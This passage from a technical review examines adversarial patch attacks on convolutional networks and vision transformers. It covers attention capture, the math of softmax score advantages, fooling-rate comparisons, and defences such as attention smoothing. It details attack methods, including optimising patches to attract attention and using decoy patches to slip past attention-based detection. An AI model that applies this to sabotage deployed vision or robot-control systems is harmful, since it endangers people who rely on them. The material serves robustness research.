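The third problem is that attackers search for unusual content. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) describes an attack on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The attack's objective measures disruption across all image tokens, including those the patch doesn't cover, so the optimisation favours content whose effects spread. Clean photographs contain no such content, so a map averaged over them doesn't measure its effects.

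An effective receptive field therefore can't replace reach in a certificate. It shows where a patch is likely to act most strongly, but researchers have to attack the network to measure how the patch actually changes the features.

### ResNet-50 under attack

Xiang and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on 5,000 random ImageNet validation images, each with a patch covering 3% of the pixels. For every image, they tried five random patch positions, optimised the patch's content for 500 steps at each, and kept the best result. Then they took the local evidence at each of the 49 positions in the final feature map and counted how often its top class was wrong.

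| | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong local predictions, clean images | 59.9% | 15.3% | 27.0% |
| Wrong local predictions, attacked images | 84.4% | 56.4% | 67.0% |
| Wrong final answers, attacked images | 99.9% | 99.1% | 95.5% |

On ImageNet, the patch made a further 24.5% of local predictions wrong, or about 12 of the 49 positions, although a 3% patch can reach all 49. This gap is consistent with influence weakening away from the centre of each receptive field, and Xiang and colleagues caution that a patch inside a feature's receptive field doesn't necessarily corrupt that feature. A different attack could flip more than 24.5%, because this one targeted only the final prediction and flipping more positions than that required wouldn't have improved the result. The attack may also have changed many scores at the positions that were already wrong.

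Under attack, almost all of the network's final predictions were wrong, even though the patch left many local predictions intact. This is clearest on ImageNette, because most of its local predictions are correct without the patch. With the patch, 44% of the positions still favoured the correct class, but the network misclassified 99.1% of the images.

The reason is the size of the scores. Xiang and colleagues plotted the local scores above 20 and found that the attack had created extremely large ones for the wrong class. Averaging lets these outweigh all the others, as in the earlier banana and toaster example. Suppose the correct class leads by an average of 3 points over 49 positions, or 147 points in total. An attacker can erase that lead by shifting 12 positions by a little over 12 points each, or a single position by 147. An aggregation rule that limits how much one position can contribute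 would prevent such large shifts from deciding the result.

The 5,000 images include some that ResNet-50 gets wrong without any patch, so the 99.9% is not a fooling rate. According to Kim and colleagues, the TorchVision version misclassifies about 24% of ImageNet's validation images. Even so, the attack made the network misclassify nearly every image it could otherwise classify correctly.

### How far attention looks in a vision transformer

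How far information travels in a vision transformer depends on what its self-attention heads learn, so there is no fixed kernel from which to derive a Gaussian. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured this distance directly in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* For each head, they averaged the pixel distance from a token to every other token, weighted by the attention the head gives each of those other tokens, over 5,000 images. A head that spread its attention evenly over a 224×224-pixel image would have an average distance of about 117 pixels.

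The main models were trained on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of about 300 million images. In the lowest layers, some heads attended mostly to nearby tokens and others to the whole image, whereas the early layers of a ResNet can only use local information. In the highest layers, every head attended across the whole image.

Whether the large models learned local heads depended on the amount of training data. When Raghu and colleagues trained ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 on ImageNet alone, the lower layers did not learn to attend locally, and the models were much less accurate. (The number after the slash is the width of a token's square in pixels.) The smaller ViT-B/32 learned local heads from ImageNet alone and performed about equally well with either dataset. This suggests that early local processing helps with recognising images, and that a large transformer needs a lot of data to learn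 it. Two transformers with identical layouts, and so identical reach, can therefore spread a patch's influence quite differently in their first layers.

They also checked whether global heads compute something different from local ones. They split the first layer's heads into groups by attention distance and compared each group's output with that of early ResNet layers. The similarity fell steadily as attention distance grew.

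Raghu and colleagues found a similar pattern in effective receptive fields, which they measured by averaging absolute gradients over 32 images for the central position in each layer. The ResNet's fields started small and grew gradually, while the transformer's were larger from the start and became much more global about halfway through the network.

Even in the transformer's late layers, where every head attends globally, a token still depended strongly on its own square of the image. The skip connections cause this by carrying the token's original content forward. When the researchers measured the attention output before the skip connection was added, the token's own square stood out far less.

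The tokens keep this local character through the final layer. Raghu and colleagues compared each final token with the image squares at all positions, and found that tokens away from the edges were most similar to their own square. ResNet features matched their own locations much less closely. The class token is the exception. Skip connections carry it mostly unchanged through the first half of the network, and later layers rewrite it heavily. The other tokens change mainly in the first half.

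The result depends on how the transformer classifies the image. When Raghu and colleagues trained a version that averages its final tokens instead of using a class token, the tokens were clearly less local. Each token alone could classify the image nearly as well as all of them together, so the evidence at one position largely reflected the rest of the image.

Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, studied DINOv2, a family of transformers trained with a newer method that uses images without labels. In the large DINOv2 model, some tokens on plain background carry information about the whole image instead of their own square. Halfway through the network, these tokens placed up to 40% of their attention on the class token. A few layers later, their vectors had grown to almost ten times the length of those of other background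 tokens. When Ma and colleagues blocked all tokens from attending to the class token, the length of these unusual vectors fell by 76%, which shows that the class token was a major cause of their growth.

So information in such a model can travel from one square to the class token and from there to a distant background token. Ma and colleagues used ordinary photographs and did not test whether an adversarial patch can exploit this route.

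Attention also doesn't always begin locally and widen with depth. *Growing to See* (2026) reports that in a transformer trained with the newer DINOv3 method, attention distance was shortest around layer 11 and then increased. Two faster training schemes moved this local phase to layers 3 to 6. The pattern that Raghu and colleagues found therefore depends on training as much as on architecture, so anyone assessing a current model needs to measure that model.

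### Watching the damage spread

Networks that label every pixel make it easier to see how far a patch's effects extend. Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, attacked seven such networks on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. They optimised a separate 200 by 200 pixel patch for each network and placed it in the centre of the image, where it covered about 2% of the area. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class and averaged it over classes, so a perfect score is 1. Their baseline was a patch of random noise that hides the same pixels.

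SegFormer, the only transformer tested, fell from 0.81 with the noise patch to 0.45 with the optimised one. Five of the six convolutional networks lost between 0.04 and 0.13. Shekhar and colleagues conclude that a patch's effects stay local in convolutional networks but not in transformers.

The sixth convolutional network, BiSeNetV2, doesn't fit this conclusion. Its score fell from 0.68 to 0.30, a slightly larger loss than SegFormer's. The comparison also includes only one transformer, and the researchers optimised its patch with a different batch size and half as many passes over the training images. Still, the large losses show that a patch covering 2% of an image can ruin predictions well beyond its borders, and BiSeNetV2's results show that this can happen without self-attention.

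## How self-attention can give one patch control over many tokens

A patch can change attention weights because they depend on the tokens, but it can't change the fixed weights of a convolution. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so more weight on the patch leaves less for the rest of the image.

### How one key can take most of the attention

Take a single query in a vision transformer with 197 tokens, and call its scaled dot product with each key that key's score. If all 197 scores are equal, each key holds 1/197 of the attention, or about 0.5%. If a patch raises one key's score by $g$ and the other 196 scores stay the same, that key's share becomes

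$$a=\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g}+196}.$$

| Score advantage $g$ | Share of the attention |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 3.6% |
| 4 | 22% |
| 5.3 | 50% |
| 8 | 94% |
| 9.9 | 99% |

An advantage of 2 has little effect, but increasing it from 4 to 8 raises the key's share of the attention from about a fifth to almost all of it.

Real attention scores are not all equal, but unequal scores don't reduce the gap required. *Learning Less Is More* (2026), which studies language models, proves that one of $N$ keys can hold a share of $1-\epsilon$ of the attention only if the highest and lowest scores differ by at least $\ln\left((N-1)(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon\right)$. For 197 tokens, the minimum difference is the same 5.3 for half the attention and 9.9 for 99%.

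A patch that touches several tokens needs a smaller score advantage per key than a patch that touches one. If a 32-pixel patch raises the scores of nine keys equally, an advantage of 3.0 for each gives them half the attention in total, and 7.6 gives them 99%.

Adding tokens helps the defender only modestly. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if all scores stay within fixed limits, every key's share of attention must shrink roughly in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of tokens $n$ grows. But the score advantage an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of $n$. An image of 384 by 384 pixels gives 577 tokens, almost three times as many as before, but the advantage a single key needs to hold half the attention rises only from 5.3 to 6.4.

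### Influence through values and through weights

A patch can change what a token sends to the others, which is its value, and how much of it they take in, which is its attention weight. In the first layer we can separate the two exactly. Consider a token outside the patch, whose query is therefore still clean, and a patch that covers one other token. That covered token has weight $a_0$ and value $v_0$ in the clean image, and $a_1$ and $v_1$ under attack. Let $\bar v$ be the attention-weighted average of all the remaining values. The patch can't change $\bar v$, because it doesn't affect how the other keys' weights compare with one another. The output of the head then changes by

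$$a_0\,(v_1-v_0)+(a_1-a_0)\,(v_1-\bar v).$$

The part with $a_0$ alone is the influence through values, and the part with $a_1-a_0$ is the influence through weights. Suppose both differences between values have length 10. With the weight fixed at 0.5%, the patch shifts the output by 0.05. If the patch also raises its weight to 50%, this adds a further shift of 4.95, almost a hundred times as much. In later layers the queries and the other values have changed too, so the two kinds of influence mix.

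An attacker can't easily offset a small attention weight with a very large value vector, because the rescaling step before self-attention limits the length of the incoming vectors. ResNet-50's final averaging had no such limit, so a few extreme local scores were enough to decide the predicted class.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that dot-product self-attention has no fixed limit on how much its output can change relative to a change in its input. A convolution has such a limit because its weights don't depend on the input. Self-attention has one only within a restricted range of inputs, and according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), that limit grows with the number of tokens and the size of the input. The rescaling step keeps a trained vision transformer within a restricted range, but the resulting limit may be far too high to protect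 it.

### Why ordinary attacks mostly miss the weights

The standard way to optimise a patch is to follow the gradient of the classifier's error. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) examined this gradient inside self-attention in *Give Me Your Attention*. An attention head computes $A(X)XW_V$, where $X$ is the matrix of tokens, $A(X)$ contains the attention weights and $W_V$ is the matrix that produces the values. By the product rule, the head's gradient is the sum of a term for changes in the attention weights and a term for changes in the values.

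In the first six layers of five vision transformers, the measured median ratio of the weight term to the value term was between 0.027 and 0.066, so the weight term was roughly one-twentieth the size of the value term. In these layers, an attack that follows the gradient therefore treats the attention weights almost as constants and works mainly through the values. The ratio rose to nearly a half in the last layers of some models, so the attack also works through the weights there.

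The softmax explains much of this. When a key holds a share $a$ of the attention, a small increase in its score raises that share at a rate of $a(1-a)$. The rate is 0.005 at a share of 0.5%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.01 at 99%. A small increase in the score therefore has almost no effect near either end, but an increase of 5.3 would raise a share of 0.5% to about 50%. Gradients at a clean image can thus understate how much a patch can change attention, just as they can miss a feature that activates only above a threshold.

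### What makes a key easy to move

Lovisotto and colleagues built an artificial attention layer to find out when one token can capture the attention of all the others. Its tokens are random $d$-dimensional vectors whose entries have mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The query matrix multiplies each token by $-w$, and the key matrix multiplies it by $w$. The attacker may change only the first token, by at most $\epsilon$ in each entry, and succeeds if the first key receives at least 99% of the attention from at least 95% of the queries.

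The attack they studied subtracts $\epsilon$ from every entry of the first token. Multiplying out the dot products shows that this raises the first key's score by

$$w^2\,\epsilon\,\mu\,\sqrt{d}$$

on average over the queries. With $w=1$, $\mu=1$ and $d=64$, the rise is $8\epsilon$, so an average gain of 9.9 takes an $\epsilon$ of about 1.24. Doubling $w$ cuts this to 0.31. In their simulations, too, the change required for success fell as the weights, the dimension or the mean grew.

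The mean $\mu$ determines how far apart the queries and keys lie. If $\mu$ is zero, they are mixed together, and moving a key towards some queries moves it away from others. If $\mu$ is large, the queries and keys form two distant clusters, so moving a key towards the queries makes it a better match for nearly all of them at once.

Trained vision transformers appear to meet all three conditions. Their dimensions are large by design, and the rescaling step before self-attention usually includes a learned shift that moves the tokens off centre. Lovisotto and colleagues gauged the size of the weights by the largest singular value of the matrix that combines queries and keys, which is the most that matrix can stretch a vector. In the first layer, this value was 0.8 before training. After training, it was 61 in ViT-B, the Base model, and 175 in DeiT-B, which has the same layout but a training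 method that needs less data. By the sixth layer, the trained values had dropped to 4.8 in ViT-B and 29 in DeiT-B.

### How far accuracy fell

Lovisotto and colleagues then attacked trained models on 1,000 ImageNet images. The patch was 16 by 16 pixels and exactly filled the top left square of the image grid. It covered 0.5% of a 224-pixel image, or 0.17% of a 384-pixel one. They compared patches optimised only to cause errors with patches also optimised to raise the score between the class token's query and the patch's key. They used the scores before the softmax for this second goal to avoid the softmax's flat regions.

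| Network | Clean accuracy | Under an ordinary attack | Under an attack that also targets attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

(T stands for Tiny, a much smaller model.)

A patch that changes one token in 197 can therefore reduce accuracy to zero. But in ViT-T, the ordinary attack did this without an attention target, so zero accuracy alone doesn't prove that the patch has to attract attention. The target made the most difference in the 384-pixel ViT-B and hardly any in the 384-pixel DeiT-B. Part of its benefit came from compensating for a weak optimiser. A simpler version of the ordinary attack left ViT-B with 13.5% accuracy, and adding the attention target cut this to 2.6%.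 The improved ordinary attack in the table cut it to 3.1% without the target.

The singular values also don't predict which model is easier to fool. DeiT-B had larger ones than ViT-B in each of the first six layers, yet it was harder to fool. A large singular value means that some change to a token could shift the scores a lot, but the attacker also needs pixels that produce that change.

### Does a patch have to attract attention?

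A patch can disrupt a detector just by drawing attention to itself. Lovisotto and colleagues showed this on DETR, an object detector that applies a transformer to the feature map of a convolutional network. They optimised a patch to attract attention in the transformer's first layer, without using the detector's output. On the version with a ResNet-101, a 64-pixel patch covering less than 0.64% of the image lowered the standard detection score from 54.4 to 2.1, while an ordinary attack with the same patch size lowered it only to 31.8. On the ResNet-50 version, the attention-only patch lowered the score only to 29.5, and at 48 pixels it did no better than the ordinary attack.

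Replacing the targeted token with its clean version brought the ResNet-101 detector's score back from 2.1 to 50.7. The same replacement raised the score only from 31.8 to 33.4 against the ordinary patch. So the attention-seeking patch worked almost entirely through one token, while the ordinary patch worked mostly through others. But the replacement restores the token's key and value together, so it can't separate their effects. A cleaner test would keep the clean attention weights and let the patch change only the value vectors.

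Rewarding a patch for attracting attention can weaken the attack. In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attacked DeiT-B with a patch filling one square. A patch optimised only to cause errors reduced accuracy to 22.1%. When they added a reward for attracting attention, accuracy fell only to 63.5%. The reward helped only after they corrected for conflicts between the two goals, and then by about 3 points. Lovisotto and colleagues argue that this is a poor reward because it applies to the attention weights after the softmax, where gradients are small.

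The patch also doesn't need to cover an area that already receives a lot of attention. DeiT-B's accuracy was less than 3 points lower with the patch on the square that received the most attention in the clean image than with it on a random square.

*DRIFT* (2026) also reports attention capture in π0, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. In a failed attempt to pick up a bowl, the area under the patch received 28% to 33% of the attention from the word "bowl" to one camera's image tokens, compared with 1.7% without the patch. That area makes up 3.5% of those image tokens. This measurement doesn't establish that the shift in attention caused the failure.

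That figure is an average over all layers and heads, so it could hide much stronger effects in a few of them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding and Defending Patched-based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer* that attention-based patches are active in only a few layers. A few layers can be enough, because the skip connections carry the effects forward.

Some defences rely on a link between attention and damage, so they suppress tokens with abnormally high attention. In *Adversarial Decoys*, Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and Buttazzo (2026) accept that adversarial tokens often need substantial attention to influence the answer, but they show that a defender can't rely on high attention to find them. They used the original patch to cause the wrong answer and optimised a separate decoy patch to push other tokens to the top of the attention ranking. On several vision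 transformers, the highest attention moved away from the original patch while much of the attack's effect remained.

This shows that the harmful token needn't rank first in attention, which is weaker than showing that it needs no attention. In the 197-token example, if the harmful key has an advantage of 5.3 and a decoy key has an advantage of 6.3, the decoy receives 58% of the attention and the harmful key still receives 21%, about forty times its equal share. The attacker also has to control a second area of the image, which falls outside a single-patch threat model.

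These experiments suggest that capturing attention makes a patch much stronger in some models but isn't always necessary. A patch could still influence other tokens through its values alone, because every token gives it at least a little attention weight in every layer. It is still unclear how much of an ordinary patch's effect comes from values, since a patch optimised mainly through the value gradient may also change the attention weights.

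### The case for spread-out attention

Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) argue that a transformer is more robust when its layers have a higher attention degree, which they define as the average number of tokens that each token in a layer attends to. This seems to contradict the case against global attention. Their paper is about finding defects in industrial products and abnormalities in medical scans. It is also called *PatchGuard*, but its method is different from the defence by Xiang and colleagues.

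When they sorted brain scans into five groups by attention degree, the groups with higher degrees lost less accuracy under attack. They then added a term to the training objective that pushes the last layer's attention towards equal weights. On VisA, a set of product photographs, this raised the score for locating defects under attack from 72.1 to 85.2 out of 100 and slightly raised the score on clean images. Making the term five times as strong reduced both scores.

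Their mathematical argument is less convincing than their measurements. They derive an upper limit on the input change that produces a given output change, and find that this limit tends to be higher when attention is spread out. But a higher upper limit doesn't show that the attacker needs a larger change. They also tested faint changes to the whole image, not adversarial patches.

A simpler reason to expect spread-out attention to help against a patch is that, if the weights stay equal, a patch on one token supplies only 0.5% of every output. This averaging does not protect against a faint change to the whole image, because the attacker can push all tokens in the same direction. The gains that Nafez and colleagues measured therefore probably have another cause, such as weights that are harder to disturb.

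Other work, not specifically about patches, links concentrated attention to fragility. In *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) found that nearly all tokens in the last layer attend to the same few tokens, and that random noise can completely change which ones. Spreading attention over more tokens reduced errors on corrupted images and slightly improved accuracy on clean ones. Gu and colleagues report that smoothing attention also helps against adversarial patches.

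*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) tested a mechanism that sharpens attention by subtracting one attention map from another. Single-layer models with this mechanism were easier to fool than ordinary ones, including with patches. The researchers attribute this to the subtraction, which can amplify small changes when the two maps respond in opposite directions, so it isn't clear that sharp attention itself causes the weakness.

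### How both accounts can be true

Nafez and colleagues describe a network in which every token attends a little to many others. Lovisotto and colleagues describe an attack that makes every token in such a network attend mostly to the patch. The patch can reach the same tokens in both cases, but the attention weights differ. A defender can't tell from a clean image's attention map whether the weights will stay spread out under attack.

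*Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) shows that if the highest and lowest attention scores never differ by more than $\delta$, no key among $L$ tokens can receive more than $e^{\delta}/L$ of the attention. For 197 tokens, this limit is 1.4% when $\delta$ is 1 and 3.8% when $\delta$ is 2. When $\delta$ is 5.3, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer restricts anything. The limit applies to attacked images only if their scores also stay within $\delta$ of each other. The training term used by Nafez and colleagues doesn't guarantee this, because it only encourages equal weights, and only in the last layer.

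The results from Fu and colleagues fit this account. When they let each pixel in a single square change by at most 8/255 of its full range, DeiT-S, a smaller DeiT, kept an accuracy of 66.8%, compared with 51.2% for ResNet-50. With no limit, accuracy fell to 6.3% for DeiT-S and 24.0% for ResNet-50. In one of their examples, a faint change to the whole image hardly altered the attention maps, while a patch clearly altered them. Diluted weights may thus protect a transformer until the attacker can change pixels enough to give one key a large score advantage.

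Restricting each token's attention to a few positions can keep a patch from influencing other tokens only if the patch can't affect which positions are chosen. In deformable attention, each token attends to a small number of positions that the network chooses based on the image. *Adversarial Attention Deficit* reports that attacks on ordinary vision transformers don't carry over to this design, but that an attacker can take control of the part that chooses the positions. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) describes the method as using one patch to steer nearby tokens' attention towards a second patch, which holds the harmful content.

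## Comparing how easily patches fool convolutional networks and vision transformers

A patch can disturb a network through self-attention in a way that fixed convolution weights don't allow, but this doesn't establish which kind of network patches fool more often. Finding out requires comparing networks that differ only in architecture, and ready-made networks rarely do. Gu and colleagues compare BiT, a scaled-up ResNet that is trained with extra data and takes images 480 pixels wide, with DeiT, which takes smaller images and is trained without extra data but with heavy augmentation (random alterations of the training images). Any of these differences could make a patch fool one network more often than the other.

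### A comparison with matched training

Gu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with the exact settings designed for DeiT-S, and ResNet-18 with those for the smaller DeiT-T. ResNet-50 and DeiT-S are close in size and clean accuracy, with 25 million weights and 78.8% for ResNet-50 and 22 million and 79.9% for DeiT-S. ResNet-18 and DeiT-T are less closely matched, with 12 million weights and 69.4% for ResNet-18 and 5 million and 72.2% for DeiT-T.

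The patch exactly filled one 16-by-16-pixel square of DeiT's grid, and the researchers attacked the ResNets at the same positions. Starting from random noise, they adjusted its pixels for 10,000 steps to make the correct class less probable, with no limit on how far a pixel could change. Each fooling rate is an average over 19,600 attacked images, which works out at 100 for each of the 196 positions. They then repeated the attack with two, three and four squares.

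| Attacked squares | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | ResNet-18 | DeiT-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 61.5% | 39.4% | 63.3% |
| 2 | 59.3% | 95.4% | 73.8% | 95.8% |
| 3 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 90.0% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% | 100% |

A patch covering 0.5% of the image fooled DeiT-S twice as often as ResNet-50. Beyond two squares the gap closes, but only because DeiT-S then misclassifies almost every image. Small patches are therefore the most informative for ranking networks.

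The transformers were still easier to fool in several variations of the attack. When the attack had to produce one particular wrong class, it succeeded on 24.9% of images for DeiT-S and 7.4% for ResNet-50. Successful attacks also took fewer steps on the transformers, on average 294 for DeiT-S compared with 455 for ResNet-50, and 65 for DeiT-T compared with 342 for ResNet-18.

DeiT-S was easier than ResNet-50 to fool with an adversarial patch, but it coped better with ordinary image corruption. Gu and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption, at the highest severity, to randomly chosen squares of each image. With 96 of the 196 squares corrupted, DeiT-S misclassified 7.4% of the images and ResNet-50 misclassified 18.2%. With the whole image corrupted, the figures were 38.9% and 49.8%.

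The researchers attribute both results to attention, which can limit the effect of random damage but which an attacker can manipulate. Their attention maps show that DeiT gives little weight to corrupted squares covering the object, while an adversarial patch draws weight towards itself.

### Position and alignment

Gu and colleagues also mapped the fooling rate at each position. The rate is nearly the same across positions for both DeiTs, while for both ResNets it is highest in the centre and lower towards the edges.

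ImageNet photographs usually have their main object in the middle, so the ResNet pattern could come from the photographs rather than the network. To check this, the researchers attacked the ResNet again using images with the object in a corner, and the centre was still the most vulnerable place. They also tested DeiT on images with strictly centred objects, and its map stayed flat. They suggest that central pixels affect more of a ResNet's features than corner pixels do, which agrees with the earlier counts of a patch's reach in ResNet-50's middle layers.

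The position of a patch therefore matters more in tests of a ResNet. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, attacking the square with the largest gradients instead of a random one lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 31.6% to 24.0%. For DeiT-S, attacking the square that received the most attention instead of a random one lowered accuracy only from 7.4% to 6.3%. A comparison that uses only random positions makes the ResNet look harder to fool than it is.

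Aligning the patch with the grid biases the comparison the other way, in favour of the attack on the transformer. A 16-pixel patch that lies across the grid lines changes up to four tokens but controls none of them completely. When Gu and colleagues placed the patch without regard to the grid, the fooling rate for DeiT-S dropped from 61.5% to 47.9%. A ResNet has no grid, so its rate should stay close to 30.6%. If so, a little under half of the original gap came from aligning the patch with the transformer's grid.

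Moving a finished patch shows the same dependence. A patch shifted by one pixel fooled DeiT-T on about 2% of images, but a patch shifted by exactly 16 pixels, onto the next square, still fooled it on almost 30%. After a 16-pixel shift, the network turns the same pixels into the same token, apart from the position vector. Patches made for the ResNets lost nearly all their effect after any shift.

### Separating attention from global reach

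A vision transformer differs from a ResNet in at least three ways that could explain these results. It cuts the image into separate squares, it mixes information from all positions from the first layer on, and it computes the mixing weights from the image. Gu and colleagues also attacked other architectures that have only some of these properties, trained under the same settings.

MLP-Mixer is the most useful case because it divides the image into squares as a vision transformer does and combines all positions starting in the first layer, but uses fixed weights instead of self-attention. Swin, by contrast, uses self-attention but limits each operation to the tokens inside a local window.

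| Network | Positions combined in the first layer | Mixing weights | Fooling rate, one square |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Neighbours | Fixed | 30.6% |
| MLP-Mixer | All | Fixed | 31.4% |
| Swin | Those in the same window | Depend on the image | Similar to convolutional networks |
| DeiT-S | All | Depend on the image | 61.5% |

MLP-Mixer did about as well as ResNet-50, although it shares DeiT-S's global reach and grid of squares, so neither property alone can explain why DeiT-S did worse. Image-dependent weights didn't make Swin easy to fool either. Of these four networks, only DeiT-S combines global mixing with weights the patch can change, and it was the vulnerable one. LeViT, which starts with convolutions and continues with self-attention, came out between the transformers and the convolutional networks.

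This is good evidence, but it rests on one or a few networks of each type, and they differ in more than the two properties in the table. For example, MLP-Mixer and Swin each differ from DeiT-S in more than one part.

Smoothing the attention comes closer to that, since it leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Gu and colleagues divided all attention scores by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 before the softmax. In the earlier example with 197 tokens, a key needed a score advantage of 5.3 to receive half the attention. With $T=2$, a key with that advantage receives less than 7% and needs an advantage of 10.6 to receive half.

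Smoothing made DeiT harder to fool at several temperatures, with little loss of clean accuracy. It also helped LeViT, but hardly changed Swin, where a patch had less attention to capture. We'd expect this pattern if captured attention causes much of the damage. It doesn't prove that attention weights are the only cause, because a higher temperature also weakens any token that had a large weight before the attack. Smoothing also doesn't stop an attacker who can raise the score advantage in proportion to $T$.

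The gradients support the same conclusion. Each patch covered 0.51% of the image, so it would have held 0.51% of the total gradient if the gradients were spread evenly. After an attack on DeiT-S, the patch held 1.98%, almost four times that amount. On ResNet-50 it held 0.42%, slightly less than an even share, although some of those patches had fooled the network.

Later work shows that Swin's good result doesn't carry over to every attack. Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, trained a generator network to produce a single patch meant to make the model predict one chosen class for any image, wherever the patch is placed. At 48 by 48 pixels, the patch succeeded on 59.5% of images for Swin-B but 6.7% for ViT-B/16. At 80 by 80 pixels, about 13% of the image, it succeeded on more than 97% for both.

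Shao attributes the difference to Swin's greater reliance on low-level features. The grid may also contribute. Swin starts from squares 4 pixels wide, so a randomly placed patch has 16 possible alignments with the grid, compared with 256 for squares 16 pixels wide. A patch designed to work at any position therefore has to work for fewer alignments. Shao used ready-made networks, so their training could also have contributed. Still, the comparison shows that windowed attention without a certificate is not a dependable defence.

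### How the ranking depends on the attack

Fu and colleagues found that either type of network can look more robust, depending on how freely the attacker may change the pixels. They varied this in two ways. First, they attacked every pixel in one square and loosened the limit on each pixel's change from 8/255 to no limit.

| Largest change to a pixel | DeiT-S accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
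| 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| 32/255 | 45.8% | 35.2% |
| 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| No limit | 6.3% | 24.0% |

DeiT-S falls behind between 32/255 and 128/255. With four attacked squares the order switches sooner: at 32/255, DeiT-S keeps 0.6% and ResNet-50 keeps 2.4%.

Then they removed the limit on each change and restricted the number of pixels instead. When the attacker controlled about 25 of the 256 pixels in a square, accuracy was 69.0% for DeiT-S and 57.0% for ResNet-50. With about 150 pixels it was 26.8% and 30.7%, and with about 250 it was 7.9% and 24.0%. When they spread those 250 pixels over 32 squares, DeiT-S was again more accurate, at 2.1% compared with 0.4% for ResNet-50.

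Fu and colleagues conclude that which architecture is easier to fool depends on how dense and how strong the changes to the image are. An adversarial patch is at the extreme end of both scales, where the transformer did worse. Results for faint or scattered changes hold for those attacks but can't be used to predict what a patch will do.

Training may explain part of the reversal. Fu and colleagues used the official pretrained networks, whose training recipes differ. With matched training, Gu and colleagues found DeiT-S slightly easier to fool even when each pixel in the square could change by only 8/255. The fooling rates were 4.1% for DeiT-S and 2.9% for ResNet-50, and they were 38.7% and 20.9% on an area of 32 by 32 pixels. The two teams also chose positions differently, so training may not account for the disagreement.

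### How much comes from training

Training can affect robustness to patches as much as architecture does. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) first compared a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S with nearly equal clean accuracies (76.9% and 76.8%). They attacked both with Texture Patch Attack, which places four patches, made from a fixed dictionary of textures, over up to 10% of the image in total. ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 19.7% and DeiT-S's to 47.7%.

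The two networks had different training recipes, however. DeiT-S had learned from images altered in three ways:

- RandAug applies random distortions.
- MixUp blends two images into one.
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and adjusts the label accordingly.

CutMix in particular trains a network on images in which one part comes from a different image. Bai and colleagues added these methods to ResNet-50's training and repeated the attack.

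| ResNet-50 trained with | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| RandAug | 77.5% | 24.3% |
| MixUp | 75.9% | 31.5% |
| CutMix | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| RandAug and CutMix | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| All three | 76.4% | 48.6% |

CutMix alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy under attack by 29 points, which eliminated the transformer's lead. When ResNet-50 was trained with all three methods, as DeiT-S was, the two networks were about equally accurate under attack. The best ResNet-50 also remained more accurate than DeiT-S when the attack used ten patches (34.5% versus 28.9%).

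This result differs from that of Gu and colleagues, who used the DeiT recipe for both networks and still found the ResNet much harder to fool, but the attacks weren't equivalent. An attacker restricted to a dictionary of textures can't search for the exact pixels that would give a token a key with an unusually high score. Fu and colleagues' findings suggest that transformers do relatively well against restricted attacks, which may be why they matched convolutional networks under the texture attack but were easier to fool in Gu and colleagues' experiment.

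A rough calculation suggests that the transformer's disadvantage against unrestricted patches does not depend on the training recipe. With the official networks and random squares, the accuracies Fu and colleagues report correspond to fooling rates of about 91% for DeiT-S and 59% for ResNet-50. Both rates are much higher than those Gu and colleagues measured, but the gap between the networks is similar, at 32 points compared with 31 with matched training.

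Normalisation can also change how easily a patch fools networks of the same architecture. Gu and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each with clean accuracy just under 94%. A version with weight standardisation, which rescales each kernel's weights, had a fooling rate of 51.3%. Adding group normalisation raised this to 71.1%. Group normalisation also extends the patch's reach to every position, but the experiment doesn't show that this caused the increase.

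This 20-point shift is two thirds of the gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. Even with the same training settings, ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation while DeiT normalises each token separately, so part of the gap could come from normalisation.

### When the attacker chooses the best position

The fooling rates in the matched comparison are averages over positions, but in the usual threat model the attacker picks the position and can succeed much more often than the average. For example, if a patch can fool a network at 60 of the 196 positions in every image, the average fooling rate is 30.6%, the same as for ResNet-50, but an attacker who tries every position always succeeds.

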